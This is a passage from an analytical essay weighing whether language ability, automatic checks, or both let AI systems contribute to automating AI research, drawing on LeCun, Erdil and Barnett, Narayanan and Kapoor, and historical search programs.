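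When Elon Musk called the result superintelligence, LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026)). This is a fair objection to the word "superintelligence", but it bears less on whether language skill is enough for AI research, because improving a language model doesn't require driving a car.

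### What else a research job contains

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett take 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and judge which ones need only abstract reasoning, in which they include writing and coding. Only six do, including just one of the five most important. Weighting the tasks by the survey's importance scores lowers the share only slightly, from 43 to 40 percent. They also had GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern. They conclude that by the time AI can take over research entirely, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

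This only partly applies to AI research. The most important task on the medical list is handling toxic materials safely, and others involve tissue samples and electron microscopes. AI researchers do none of these, but they do plan and direct studies all the time, which is also on the list. Erdil and Barnett say that research takes coordination with other people and the ability to finish complex projects over long periods, and AI research still requires both even though its experiments run on computers.

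So far the order of events looks different from what Erdil and Barnett expected, at least for partial automation. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Meanwhile the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machines could translate nearly as well as people almost a decade ago. This suggests that AI can do a substantial share of AI research before it replaces people in many simpler jobs. It doesn't refute their claim, which concerns complete automation.

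Their second argument, also discussed in the previous section, is that automated researchers will run short of compute. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and say that a value like this would stop a runaway improvement in software before it reached a factor of ten. This is consistent with the previous section's formula, in which unlimited labour raises output by a factor of only 5 if labour and compute have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.7. They admit that there is no good estimate for AI research and that it might be an unusual case.

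Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about a later stage, the step from invention to practical benefit. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which changed the world without being a superhuman agent. Narayanan extended the argument in a July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little at first, and took 40 years to work out that they should rearrange the whole factory. A new medicine needs trials that can take 10 to 15 years, however quickly somebody designs it.

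Most of these delays come after a technology is invented, but the self-improvement loop runs during invention. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its own model on its own code, and its staff are unusually keen to try it. Narayanan's team found that over about two years agents' accuracy rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, but unreliable agents do less harm inside an AI company. A laboratory can tolerate unpredictable failures that a hospital can't, because it can run an agent ten times and keep the best result, if it has a way to tell which result is best.

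Narayanan accepts much of this. He thinks companies may achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, but he says the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes and a program keeps those that work, which he calls glorified hyperparameter search (trying out different settings). At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide AI research community. He expects the first kind to improve speed and efficiency, because a program can measure them, but doubts that it will automatically lead to the second. He says that people who sleep on a problem may see it in a better way the next morning, and that today's AI systems can't improve their own grasp of a problem like that.

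### Checks without language, and language without checks

If laboratories had their current chips, test suites and reinforcement learning but had never pretrained a model on text, they might have to search through too many possible solutions. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program based on the idea that a machine can solve any problem if it can search for solutions and check them. As LeCun and Manyika recount, the search is usually far too large. A salesman who has to visit 10 cities and return home can choose among 181,440 routes. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, although measuring any one of them takes very little time.

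Such laboratories would still have had some successes. AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind system with no language, was trained to treat matrix multiplication as a game and found faster methods for some sizes of matrix. AutoML programs had long searched through settings that people listed for them. AI would have played superhuman Go and made some important code faster. But a person would have had to turn each problem into a game or a list, and the system could not have read a bug report. A self-improvement loop could hardly have started, because nearly all the research work would have been preparing problems for the machine, which people would have had to do.

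Without automatic checks, these laboratories would still have had fluent models such as Codex, which learned by imitation. Researchers would have used Codex much as Ajeya Cotra's acquaintances used ChatGPT. A slow loop might well have started, with people running the code and finding the mistakes.

It would have been hard to speed up, because reinforcement learning needs a judgement on every attempt, and people must make it if a program can't. Eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks make 800,000 attempts to judge. At half an hour each, experts would need 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person, and would have to repeat part of it for the next model. LeCun makes a similar point about having experts write example answers, which he says gets ridiculously expensive as the range of questions grows. Other language models could do the judging for almost nothing, but they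 might miss the same mistakes as the model being trained.

### Which of the three readings holds up

The idea that language skill is enough for research has the least support. GPT-4 wrote excellent English but made almost no progress on the test of experiment design. Later agents, such as those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, failed more because of poor judgement than poor comprehension. Language skill may be nearly enough for summarising papers or applying a written principle, but these are small parts of a research project.

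The idea that only checks mattered explains a lot more, including the most consistent pattern in the evidence, the gap between agents' results on scored tasks and on open questions. It doesn't explain why agents beat the statistical search in Auto-Research Arena, or how Opus 5 could predict experiments in a setting it had no records for. In both cases the advantage came from knowledge the model had before checking began.

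The remaining view, that language skill is a starting point, fits best, with one correction. The early code models showed that English alone wasn't enough. AI got its start from the huge written record of people's work, including programs, error messages and arguments about both. It then improved most where its work was easiest to check. If this is right, AI should keep improving quickly at any part of research for which somebody can build a good check, and more slowly at the rest. Better ways to measure research results would then matter about as much as better models.

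Among the sceptics, Erdil and Barnett come closest to denying that language skill gave AI a way to contribute to its own improvement. They expect progress to come mainly from more compute and from automation across the economy, and they think a feedback loop confined to AI research is unlikely. Fedorenko and colleagues deny only that language is the medium of thought, which leaves open the question of AI improving itself. Mahowald and colleagues were right that fluent models would need further training and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may improve itself in the laboratory but dispute how far the effects would reach.

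LeCun regards language models as a dead end and thinks human-level AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. But he also expects AI systems to work as diligent research assistants, possibly better than people at solving individual problems, while people decide what to work on. An assistant that can write and run experiments can do so for JEPA, his own approach, as easily as for language models. If JEPA is better, language models may help people find that out sooner, and the loop would continue with a different kind of system.
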